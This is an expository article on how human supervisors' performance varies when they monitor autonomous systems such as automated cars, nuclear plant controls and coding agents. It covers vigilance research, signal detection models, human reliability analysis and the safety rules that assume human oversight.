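# Human performance variability as a risk in supervising autonomous systems

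## What supervisors of autonomous systems do and how their performance varies

Human performance variability in supervising autonomous systems means the differences in how well people monitor a machine, notice its failures and correct them. Performance varies between people, and in the same person over hours or months. An autonomous system here is any machine or program that carries out a task by itself for a time, such as a car that steers and brakes, a chemical plant's control system or a software agent that writes code. Few of these work well enough to run unsupervised, so designers and regulators assign a human supervisor, who monitors the system and can approve, correct or take over its actions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard it as a critical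 and perhaps final safeguard.

Unlike a fuse, a supervisor may perform differently at four in the morning than at noon. If the case for a system's safety relies on a person to catch its failures, that case is weaker while the person's performance is impaired. Engineers have tried two main responses. Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does, or what it hands over, in response to events or to the supervisor's condition or performance. Adaptive feedback changes the information, alerts or coaching that the supervisor receives.

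### The job, in a car and at a code editor

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. For example, a driver may supervise a car that keeps its lane and distance on a motorway but requires the driver to watch the road. After an uneventful hour, the lane markings split at roadworks, and the car starts to follow the old line towards a barrier. The driver has to be looking, see the drift, work out that the car is following the wrong line and not changing lanes on purpose, and steer back. Takeover time runs from the failure, or from the car's request for help if it issues one, until the driver has effective control. The time budget is the time available before the failure becomes unrecoverable, here perhaps a few seconds.

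A programmer who reviews a coding agent goes through the same steps more slowly. The programmer describes a feature, and the agent, a program built on a language model, plans the change and edits the files. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave this job to 36 people working in Python. They could read the agent's code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run a set of checks that had to pass before they handed the work on. In some tasks the agent's code was wrong and the checks failed, with a comment that exposed the problem. In others the code broke a less obvious requirement but still passed the checks, so only the code itself could reveal the defect. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much coding agents do alone, surveyed 21 experienced users of such agents. Their most common concern, named by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that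 pass review.

Unlike the driver, who is short of time, the programmer often has plenty of time but too little evidence. An agent that runs commands can leave the programmer short of time as well, since some commands can't be undone. Supervising a coding agent is no longer rare. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says the tool's users average 20 hours a week with it.

The harm from a supervisor's lapse depends partly on what the system does in the meantime. A supervisor is in the loop when the system waits for the person's decision, and on the loop when it acts unless the person intervenes. A driver supervising an automated car is on the loop, because the car keeps moving even when the driver looks away. Claude Code puts its user in the loop by default, asking for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. This gives the user a chance to object, but the user may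 approve without looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Some users change the supervision arrangement themselves. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a news summary of an Anthropic study, experienced users drift towards automatic approval but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They have moved from in the loop to on the loop, which may be a sensible use of limited attention if faulty actions look unusual. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that on-the-loop monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. It recommends choosing the arrangement by the stakes, with a person in the loop for decisions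 that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why these jobs are hard, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates coding agents by four decades and deals with process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving the operator only the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and, when it fails, takes over or calls someone more experienced.

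Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. A once-skilled operator who has since only monitored the process may perform like a beginner, and can't easily tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too. People retrieve best what they use often, and the kind of knowledge that helps with an unfamiliar fault develops only through use and feedback. An operator who has to take over at once also has no time to build an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The operator faces all these problems when something is already wrong and the job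 requires more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Bainbridge, citing research from 1950, holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, which is why the plant's owners installed it.

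This leads to her best-known conclusion, that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that seems absurd. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the plant.

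Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and from what she knew of plants. She reported no experiment of her own and didn't say how fast skill fades or how much worse an out-of-practice operator performs, so her paper is best read as a set of predictions. She predicted that the next generation of operators could not be expected to have the skill that operators of her day had learned by controlling plants manually and still relied on. A person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about everyday AI use reported something similar, saying that their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. One remark is weak evidence, but *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) also finds Bainbridge's original warnings still pertinent and adds five new ironies, including the difficulty of understanding an AI system at all.

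Researchers have named different ways in which monitoring fails, and *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) treats several of them together as the out-of-the-loop problem. Vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare events as a watch goes on. Loss of situation awareness means the supervisor no longer correctly understands what the system is doing and what it will do next. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links it to situations in which other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias is deferring to an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself.

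In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish automation bias from complacency by what the machine did wrong. People show automation bias when they follow bad advice from the machine, and complacency when they fail to notice that it gave no advice when it should have. Complacency also differs from vigilance decrement. A well-rested driver can be complacent in the first minute of a trip simply because the car has never made a mistake.

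### Three sources of variation

These lapses occur unevenly. The cause that changes fastest, over minutes and hours, is operator state, the supervisor's short-term condition. It includes alertness, fatigue, workload, trust in the system and self-confidence. Heavy workload is an obvious danger, but too little work may also do harm. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit an undemanding task, so a driver with nothing to do would have less attention available when it is suddenly needed. Other explanations for the harm are possible. Self-confidence influences how carefully a person checks. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the person's actual performance.

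Learning stage is how far someone has progressed from novice to proficient on a particular task. It can change within one session on a simple task and over months on a real job. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (Yuh and Jain, 2026) defines four stages for people learning to land a simulated drone. A novice crashes or lands unsafely. An advanced beginner may crash, land unsafely, or land safely. A competent learner no longer crashes but still makes some unsafe landings, and a proficient learner lands safely every time. Outcomes vary most among advanced beginners, who can succeed but not yet reliably. This applies to supervisors as well, although these learners were flying the drone, at times with automatic assistance, and not supervising it. A supervisor who passes a certification test as an advanced beginner might well fail it the following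 day.

Expertise is lasting skill in the underlying task, such as driving or programming, as distinct from familiarity with the automation. People usually build it over years and, if Bainbridge is right, lose it slowly through disuse. A person can have high expertise at an early learning stage, or the reverse. For example, a programmer with twenty years of experience may be in her first week with a coding agent, while a heavy user of agents may never have learned to program well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes domain experts, who have the background to judge whether an output is correct, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures.

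Within-person variation is change in one supervisor's performance over minutes, shifts or months, and it comes mostly from operator state and learning stage. Between-person variation is the stable difference among supervisors, which comes partly from expertise and presumably partly from temperament. Parasuraman and Riley, in a paper on how people use and misuse automation, judged that people differ enough to make it difficult to predict who will rely on an automated system. Employers can address between-person variation through careful selection, but this does not stop a good supervisor from performing worse when exhausted.

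Distinguishing lasting differences between people from changes within one person requires repeated measurements of the same people. Each participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues faced two silent defects. Sixteen of the 36 caught one and missed the other. The published totals imply that six caught both, thirteen missed both, and one missed the only defect that counted. Participants caught 39 percent of the defects overall. If every participant had had a 39 percent chance of catching each defect, about five would have caught both and thirteen would have missed both, so these counts are not evidence that some participants were better reviewers than others. The programming tasks also differed widely in difficulty, so catching one defect and missing the other does not necessarily mean that a participant changed in between. Lasting differences probably did exist, since people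 who rated their Python skills higher caught more defects, but two defects per person are too few to show them.

### Hits, misses and thresholds

Much of the research describes performance using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they act. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to the oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Each action by the system is either sound or faulty, and the supervisor either intervenes or lets it pass. Stopping a faulty action is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and stopping a sound action is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of faulty actions that the supervisor does not stop in time, so it includes cases such as a driver seeing a barrier too late to intervene.

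Sensitivity is how well a person tells failures from normal operation. The response threshold is how much evidence the person needs before acting. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Here *d′* is sensitivity and *c* is the threshold. *H* is the share of failures the supervisor catches, and *F* is the share of sound actions the supervisor stops. *Z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1.

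Suppose a supervisor has a sensitivity of 2. With a threshold of 0, they catch 84 percent of failures and wrongly stop 16 percent of sound actions. If their threshold rises to 1, perhaps because interruptions annoy people and the system has behaved well for weeks, they catch 50 percent of failures and wrongly stop about 2 percent of sound actions. Their miss rate has tripled, but their ability to recognise a failure has not changed. Training them to recognise failures would therefore be the wrong remedy, though it might be the right one for someone with low sensitivity.

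### Why an average score misleads

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) concludes that studies of whether human oversight works have produced mixed results. This may be partly because they look for a single verdict on performance. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 actions by an automated system, 20 are faulty. A supervisor who catches 18 of the faulty actions and wrongly stops 28 sound ones has judged 97 percent of the actions correctly, while one who never intervenes scores 98 percent. When failures are rare, as they are in most systems that people only supervise, a supervisor can score higher on accuracy by never intervening.

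Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked alone, so they made a different mix of errors. People who could explore the AI's evidence without seeing a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those with no AI. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the finding about knowledge may not extend to professionals. The experiment does show that overall accuracy can stay about the same while the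 mix of errors changes. This matters in supervision because the two kinds of error are rarely equally serious, as when braking needlessly is a nuisance but missing a barrier can kill someone.

Averages also combine results from different people and hours. Two control rooms may each catch nine in ten failures over a year, but one does so steadily while the other catches almost all failures by day and far fewer at night. If the night failures are more serious, the second room is more dangerous than its yearly average suggests. If a larger share of failures later occurs at night, the second room will catch fewer than nine in ten, while the first room's rate will stay the same. Similarly, if drivers have five seconds to take over, a mean takeover time of three seconds is weak evidence of safety without knowing how often drivers take longer than five.

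## Models and safety rules: how variation becomes risk

The share of takeovers that come too late depends on both the average takeover time and how widely takeover times vary. Basic probability theory shows how large the effect of variation is, and two other ways in which uneven performance causes harm. The worked examples in the next three subsections use round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements of real supervisors.

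### Spread

Suppose a car fails in a way that leaves the driver *B* seconds to act, and the driver needs *T* seconds. The risk is the probability that *T* exceeds *B*. Response times tend to cluster at short values with a long tail of slow ones, so modellers often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the median time is *m* and the standard deviation of the logarithm is *σ*, then

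$$P(T > B) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(B/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

For example, suppose the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the time budget is 7 seconds. Raising the log standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the share of takeovers that come too late from about 0.5 percent to about 4.3 percent, although the median stays the same and the mean rises only from 2.7 to 3.0 seconds. If the log standard deviation stayed at 0.4, the median would have to rise to 3.5 seconds to produce as many late takeovers.

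Two different groups of drivers can both be late 4.3 percent of the time overall. In one group, every driver varies equally from one occasion to the next and is late 4.3 percent of the time. In the other, some drivers are also consistently slower than others. Here the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is 0.4 within drivers and 0.45 between them, which combine to about 0.6 because variances add. A driver of median speed in this group is late only 0.5 percent of the time, while a driver two standard deviations slower is late on more than a third of occasions. Screening drivers could remove much of the risk in the second group but none in the first.

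Time budgets vary too. If the budget has a median of 7 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.3, the two spreads combine in the same way, and late takeovers rise from 0.5 to 2 percent. This calculation holds only if slow drivers are no more likely than quick ones to face short budgets.

### Coincidence

A hypothetical supervisor is alert for 90 percent of a shift and misses 5 percent of failures while alert. For the other 10 percent of the shift, the supervisor is drowsy and misses 60 percent. If failures are spread evenly across the shift, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5 percent. If half of the failures occur during the drowsy periods, the rate rises to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 32.5 percent, even though the supervisor is no drowsier than before.

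To put this generally, let *m* be the probability that the supervisor would miss a failure at a given moment, and *f* the rate at which failures occur at that moment. Averaging over time gives

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{E[mf]}{E[f]} = E[m] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,f)}{E[f]}$$

The covariance is positive when the machine fails more often at times when the supervisor is more likely to miss the failure. Here it adds 22 percentage points to the 10.5. An engineer who multiplies the machine's average failure rate by the supervisor's average miss rate leaves it out.

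If half of the failures occur in the tenth of the time when the driver is drowsy, failures are nine times as frequent in drowsy periods as in alert ones, which is a strong association. If they are only twice as frequent, the miss rate is 15 percent. Such an association usually requires a common cause. Night is an obvious candidate, because darkness can degrade a camera's view while the late hour makes the driver sleepy. The covariance can also be negative, and a manager can try to make it so by using a fatigue curve to send difficult cases to rested reviewers.

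### Threshold

Misses also rise with the response threshold, even when sensitivity stays the same. For sound actions, the evidence that something is wrong follows a bell curve with its centre at 0, and for faulty actions one with its centre at the sensitivity *d′*. The supervisor intervenes when the evidence exceeds a threshold *k*, so

$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi(k - d'), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = 1 - \Phi(k)$$

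The threshold *c* in the earlier formula is *k* measured from the midpoint between the two curves, so *k* = *c* + *d′*/2. The supervisor described earlier, with a sensitivity of 2, raised *k* from 1 to 2, which increased misses from 16 to 50 percent.

A supervisor may have good reason to make that move. If *p* is the share of actions that are faulty, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

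$$k^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

If a miss is 140 times as bad as a false alarm and 7 in 1,000 actions are faulty, the best threshold is about 1. If engineers then improve the machine until only 1 in 1,000 actions is faulty, the best threshold rises to about 2, and a supervisor who follows it misses about half of the failures. Uncaught failures per million actions fall from about 1,100 to about 500, so the combined system is only a little more than twice as safe even though the machine fails one-seventh as often.

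Differences in threshold between equally able people also increase errors. Suppose everyone in a control room has a sensitivity of 2, but half of them use a threshold of 0 and half use a threshold of 2. Together they miss 26 percent of failures and stop 26 percent of sound actions. Both figures would be 16 percent if everyone used the average threshold of 1. An analyst who pooled their records would compute a sensitivity of only 1.3, and could mistake the difference in thresholds for a lack of skill.

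### Human reliability analysis

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have estimated probabilities like these for decades, in a practice called human reliability analysis. They break an accident into human tasks, such as starting emergency cooling before a vessel runs dry, and estimate how likely the crew is to fail at each. Many methods start from a base error rate and multiply it by performance shaping factors, numbers that represent conditions such as stress, poor procedures or lack of time.

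SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses in some of its regulatory work, is one of the simpler methods. The analyst starts from an error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosis (working out what is happening) or 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier for the error rate, which is 1 for a normal condition, larger for a bad one, and smaller for some good ones.

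$$P(\text{error}) = P_{\text{base}} \times F_1 \times F_2 \times \dots \times F_8$$

For illustration, if tiredness multiplies the error rate by 5 and stress by 2, the probability of a diagnosis error rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. Two more factors of 5 would raise that probability to 250 percent, which is impossible. When several factors are bad, SPAR-H analysts therefore apply a correction that in effect multiplies the odds of an error rather than the probability, which gives about 72 percent here.

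SPAR-H accounts for expertise and operator state through experience and fitness for duty, but gives each only one rating. An analyst who rates fitness as normal assumes a typical crew on a typical day. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, found SPAR-H reliable and easy to use, but they note that its main handbook doesn't clearly explain where the multipliers come from.

Simple multiplication also ignores links between the factors. In a University of Maryland dissertation, Groth (2009) found such links in almost every set of factors that analysts use, but few methods that can account for them. Suppose tiredness and overload each multiply errors by 5, and each is present in a tenth of shifts. If they occur independently, a base error rate of 1 percent rises to an average of about 2 percent. If they always occur together, the average is 3.4 percent, and the difference between the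 two averages is again a covariance.

### Nuclear crews in a simulator

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) tested how well human reliability analysis (HRA) methods predict how crews perform in simulated accidents. Fourteen licensed crews worked through basic and complicated versions of two kinds of accident at a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions from detailed descriptions of the scenarios, without seeing the crews' results.

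In one accident, a tube ruptured inside a steam generator, a vessel in which water from the reactor heats other water to make steam. In the basic version, all the crews identified and isolated the damaged generator, and only one exceeded the time limit. In the complicated version, a broken steam line and missing radiation readings hid the rupture. Seven of the 14 crews exceeded the time limit, though all of them eventually found the rupture.

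Performance varied most visibly when the steam generators lost their water supply. The crew then has to cool the reactor by a different route, which the procedures require once the level in two of the three generators falls below 12 percent. In the complicated version of the scenario, two of the three level readings were wrong and never fell that low. Of the ten crews the researchers could analyse, three started the cooling before the generators ran dry, and seven started between 4 and 24 minutes afterwards. Only one of the three had worked out that the readings were wrong. The other two had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which met a separate criterion for starting.

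These crews came from the same plant and used the same procedures. Neither experience nor stress separated the crews that did well from those that did badly, although every crew had some experienced operators. The researchers instead found differences in how crew members worked together. Some crews watched how the levels changed over time, while others relied on momentary readings. In one late crew, the operators suspected the readings but their shift supervisor disagreed. The researchers ran the crews one operator short, which made monitoring harder than usual. Each crew attempted each version only once, so the results cannot show whether a slow crew would be slow again.

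The analysts' predictions varied even more. After NRC excluded the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the rest still differed by up to about a hundredfold in the tube-rupture accidents and by roughly tenfold in the loss of water supply. Many analysts underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest tasks. Most methods describe one representative crew and do not explicitly account for differences between crews. No method gave consistently cautious estimates, although regulators often assume that some do and use those methods for a first screening. Some teams described in detail, and often accurately, how crews might fail, but this did not reliably improve their probability estimates.

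Some predictions were too pessimistic. Every crew that started the alternative cooling late still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most analysts had expected an initial failure to make a second one much more likely, and they gave too little weight to new information that could help a crew recover. Once the generators were dry, for example, the level readings became flat lines at different heights, which made the instrument fault easier to recognise.

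The simulator data cannot show which estimates were right for the easier tasks. When none of 14 crews fails, the 90 percent uncertainty range for the true failure rate runs from about 0.01 percent to 13 percent. Many crews failed at the hard tasks, so the evidence there is stronger, including the evidence that analysts were too optimistic.

A smaller study at an American plant's training simulator tested whether the disagreement came from the methods or from the people using them. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, compared nine teams of analysts, two using each of four methods and one using a hybrid. The teams could visit the plant and interview its training staff. Teams using the same method usually gave estimates within about a factor of ten of each other. All four crews failed at the hardest task, and many teams had again underestimated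 its difficulty.

Liao and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to judgements that the methods left open, such as which steps to include when estimating how long a task takes. They warned that small differences in the time window can produce large differences in the estimated error rate. In the takeover model above, with a log standard deviation of 0.4, shortening the time budget from 7 to 5 seconds likewise raises late takeovers from 0.5 percent to about 4 percent.

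These were trained teams responding to emergencies that analysts had studied for years. There is less evidence for predicting how often a lone driver or programmer will catch a new machine's errors, and it would not be surprising if such a prediction were off by a factor of ten.

### What the rules assume about people

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, puts numbers on what drivers can do. For each hazard that a malfunction could cause, engineers rate the severity of the harm, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well people can control it. Controllability has four classes:

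| Class | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general |
| C1 | 99 percent or more |
| C2 | 90 to 99 percent |
| C3 | Less than 90 percent |

The three ratings together determine how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the relevant part of the car. For a severe hazard in a common situation, moving from C1 to C2 raises the requirement by one level.

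Extra spread alone can cause such a move. In the first takeover example, 99.5 percent of takeovers succeed, which would fit C1. With the wider spread, 95.7 percent succeed, which would fit C2, although the median driver is as fast as before. The match is loose because the classes are based on the share of drivers, while the example uses the share of takeovers. A C2 rating could mean that a few drivers nearly always fail or that many fail occasionally.

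Engineers who apply the standard also assume that the driver is fit to drive (not tired, for instance), has a licence and obeys the law. This assumption leaves one of the main sources of variation out of the estimate. The supervisor in the coincidence example catches 95 percent of failures when alert, which would fit C2, but 89.5 percent when drowsy periods are included, which would fit C3.

The evidence for a class can be limited. The standard's guidance accepts a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope with the hazard as support for C2. With 95 percent confidence, that result shows only that at least 86 percent of similar drivers would cope, less than the 90 percent C2 requires. Showing 90 percent would take 29 successes without a failure, and showing the 99 percent needed for C1 would take 299.

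The ISO 26262 standard covers malfunctions. A car can follow an old lane marking towards a barrier without malfunctioning, if its software is working as designed in a situation the design cannot handle. ISO 21448 covers hazards of that kind.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorway-like roads without requiring the driver to watch the road. When the driver must take over, the system issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a manoeuvre to stop the car, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. If the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start immediately.

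So in an ordinary handover, the driver has at least 10 seconds. With the illustrative median of 2.5 seconds and the wider spread, about 1 percent of drivers would still be late, though measured takeover times depend heavily on what the driver was doing beforehand. The regulation's stronger protection is that the car stops if the driver never responds. A stationary car in a motorway lane is dangerous, but less so than a moving car that nobody controls. A safe handover also depends on the system controlling the car properly for those 10 seconds. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in that time.

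The system also has to check that the driver is available. It needs at least two separate signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. This should detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but a driver who is awake and takes over within the time limit may still misread the traffic.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a maximum miss rate, a minimum time budget or a limit on how long someone may monitor without a break. A provider could therefore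 comply with the wording without measuring how often tired or busy people miss the system's errors, although technical standards may yet fill this gap.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The second check helps less if both people tend to make errors at the same time. Suppose each wrongly confirms 5 percent of false matches when alert and 60 percent when drowsy, and each is drowsy a tenth of the time. If their drowsy periods are unrelated, both will wrongly confirm about 1.1 percent of false matches. If they work the same night shift and become drowsy together, the figure is about 3.8 percent.

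These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, or to most coding agents, because writing software is not a listed high-risk use.

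### Missing people and assumed distributions

Many engineers who study uncertainty in automated machines do not study the uncertainty that comes from people. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 186 studies of systems in which software senses and controls physical processes, such as drones, power grids and automated cars. Only 21 of the studies, or 11 percent, dealt with uncertainty from human interaction, whereas 89 dealt with uncertainty about whether a system meets its safety goals or specification. One of the 21 examined how mind-wandering affects a driver's braking and taking back control in a partly automated car.

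A separate count in the survey finds 44 studies that mention people as a source of uncertainty, so the result depends on how one classifies the papers. Khan and colleagues searched mainly software engineering and related journals and conferences, and they do not claim that the survey is strictly systematic. Human factors research often appears elsewhere. The count is therefore evidence about what these engineers study, but only weak evidence about how much research on supervisors exists.

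When engineers do include human performance in a model, they often have to assume how its variation is distributed. Herberger and Boring, for example, tried two alternative distributions for how often each level of the SPAR-H factors occurs. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and continuing reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations.

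The choice of distribution can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. The lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.4 has a mean of 2.7 seconds and an ordinary standard deviation of 1.1 seconds. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts only about 7 in 100,000 takeovers beyond 7 seconds, about one-seventieth as many as the lognormal. The two distributions differ most among the slowest responses, and a small experiment records few or none of these.

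Detailed records from simulators could replace some of these assumptions. In *InSight-R*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose logging how operators use a simulated nuclear control room and marking the steps where they make mistakes or sometimes take unusually long. Measuring rare outcomes would still require a lot of data. An experimenter would need about 600 independent takeovers, none of them late, to show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.5 percent of takeovers are late.

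## Laboratory experiments on attention while monitoring

In a laboratory, researchers can create as many failures as they need to measure a miss rate. They also know when each failure began, what else the participant was doing and how long the participant had been watching. Laboratory experiments are therefore good evidence on why people miss failures, but a poor guide to how often people miss them at work.

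### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he recreated the operators' working conditions in a laboratory. Servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They responded whenever they saw a double jump. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 percent in the second, and 27 to 28 percent after that.

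Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective visual attention is based on Mackworth's research, but his clock test supports a weaker claim. Most of the decline in performance occurred within the first hour, and the men still caught nearly three-quarters of the double jumps at the end of the watch.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

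The smooth curve of early decline describes groups better than individuals. Hemmerich and colleagues note that one person's results over a session rarely follow it, so a manager could not use it to decide when a particular supervisor needs relief.

### What changes during a watch

A person who starts to miss double jumps may have raised their response threshold, lost sensitivity or simply stopped looking for a while. False alarms help to distinguish these explanations. A higher threshold reduces both hits and false alarms, whereas a loss of sensitivity alone reduces only hits. A person who has looked away produces neither hits nor false alarms, which in the data can look like a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity.

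Researchers disagreed from the start about what caused the decline. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a higher threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman showed in 1979 that the cause could depend on the task. He had four groups listen to sounds for 45 minutes. Two groups listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. The other two heard a series of tones and listened for one that was slightly louder, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Within each pair, one group heard 15 sounds a minute and the other 30. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which suggests a rising threshold. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the usual loudness and heard 30 sounds a minute.

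A later meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies (See and colleagues, 1995) found that sensitivity fell over the session in the large majority of conditions. This suggested that sensitivity losses were more common than earlier work had indicated. Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that many of these losses could be artefacts, because people doing an easy task raise so few false alarms at the start that the experimenter cannot detect a further drop.

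For example, suppose someone has a true sensitivity of 4 throughout a session, but their threshold rises and their hit rate drops from 93 to 69 percent. Their false-alarm rate should drop from 0.6 to 0.02 percent. If each part of the session contains 200 ordinary events, the experimenter will probably see about one false alarm in the first part and none in the last. Zero false alarms would make the estimated sensitivity infinite, so analysts usually replace the zero with a small positive number. With one common correction, measured sensitivity falls from about 3.9 to 3.3, although true sensitivity has not changed.

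Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to pick out four-legged animals from a stream of words. One group's stream also included other animals, which are easier to mistake for a target than household objects are. When the researchers compared only responses to targets and to these similar words, the threshold still rose during the session, but sensitivity did not fall. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the Thomson group's reasoning and methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree that the group ignored much of the earlier research. Other researchers have since estimated the threshold, sensitivity and lapses of attention separately. McCarley and Yamani found that the threshold rose, sensitivity fell and lapses increased during a session, but later studies using the same approach have found consistent evidence only for the changes in threshold and lapses.

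The evidence is therefore strongest for the rise in threshold. Sensitivity probably falls in some tasks, especially fast ones that require people to remember a standard, but older studies may have overstated the drop.

Raising the threshold may also be a reasonable adjustment. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which suggests that participants start by expecting too many signals and then respond less often to match the actual rate. The formula in the previous section also gives a higher best threshold when signals are rarer. Someone who has just trained with a simulated failure every few minutes may start work with too low a threshold and raise it over the first hours. They would then miss more failures, even if they were neither tired nor bored.

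### Depleted, bored or distracted

Researchers disagree about why attention lapses. Some argue that watching for rare events is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can replenish it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite supporting studies in which performance declined more on more demanding tasks, and others in which sleep deprivation worsened the decline. Other researchers argue that monitoring is too undemanding, so people become bored and do it mindlessly. Supporting evidence includes experiments in which people did worse on an easy task than when they had two tasks, and others in which making a task more varied or engaging improved performance.

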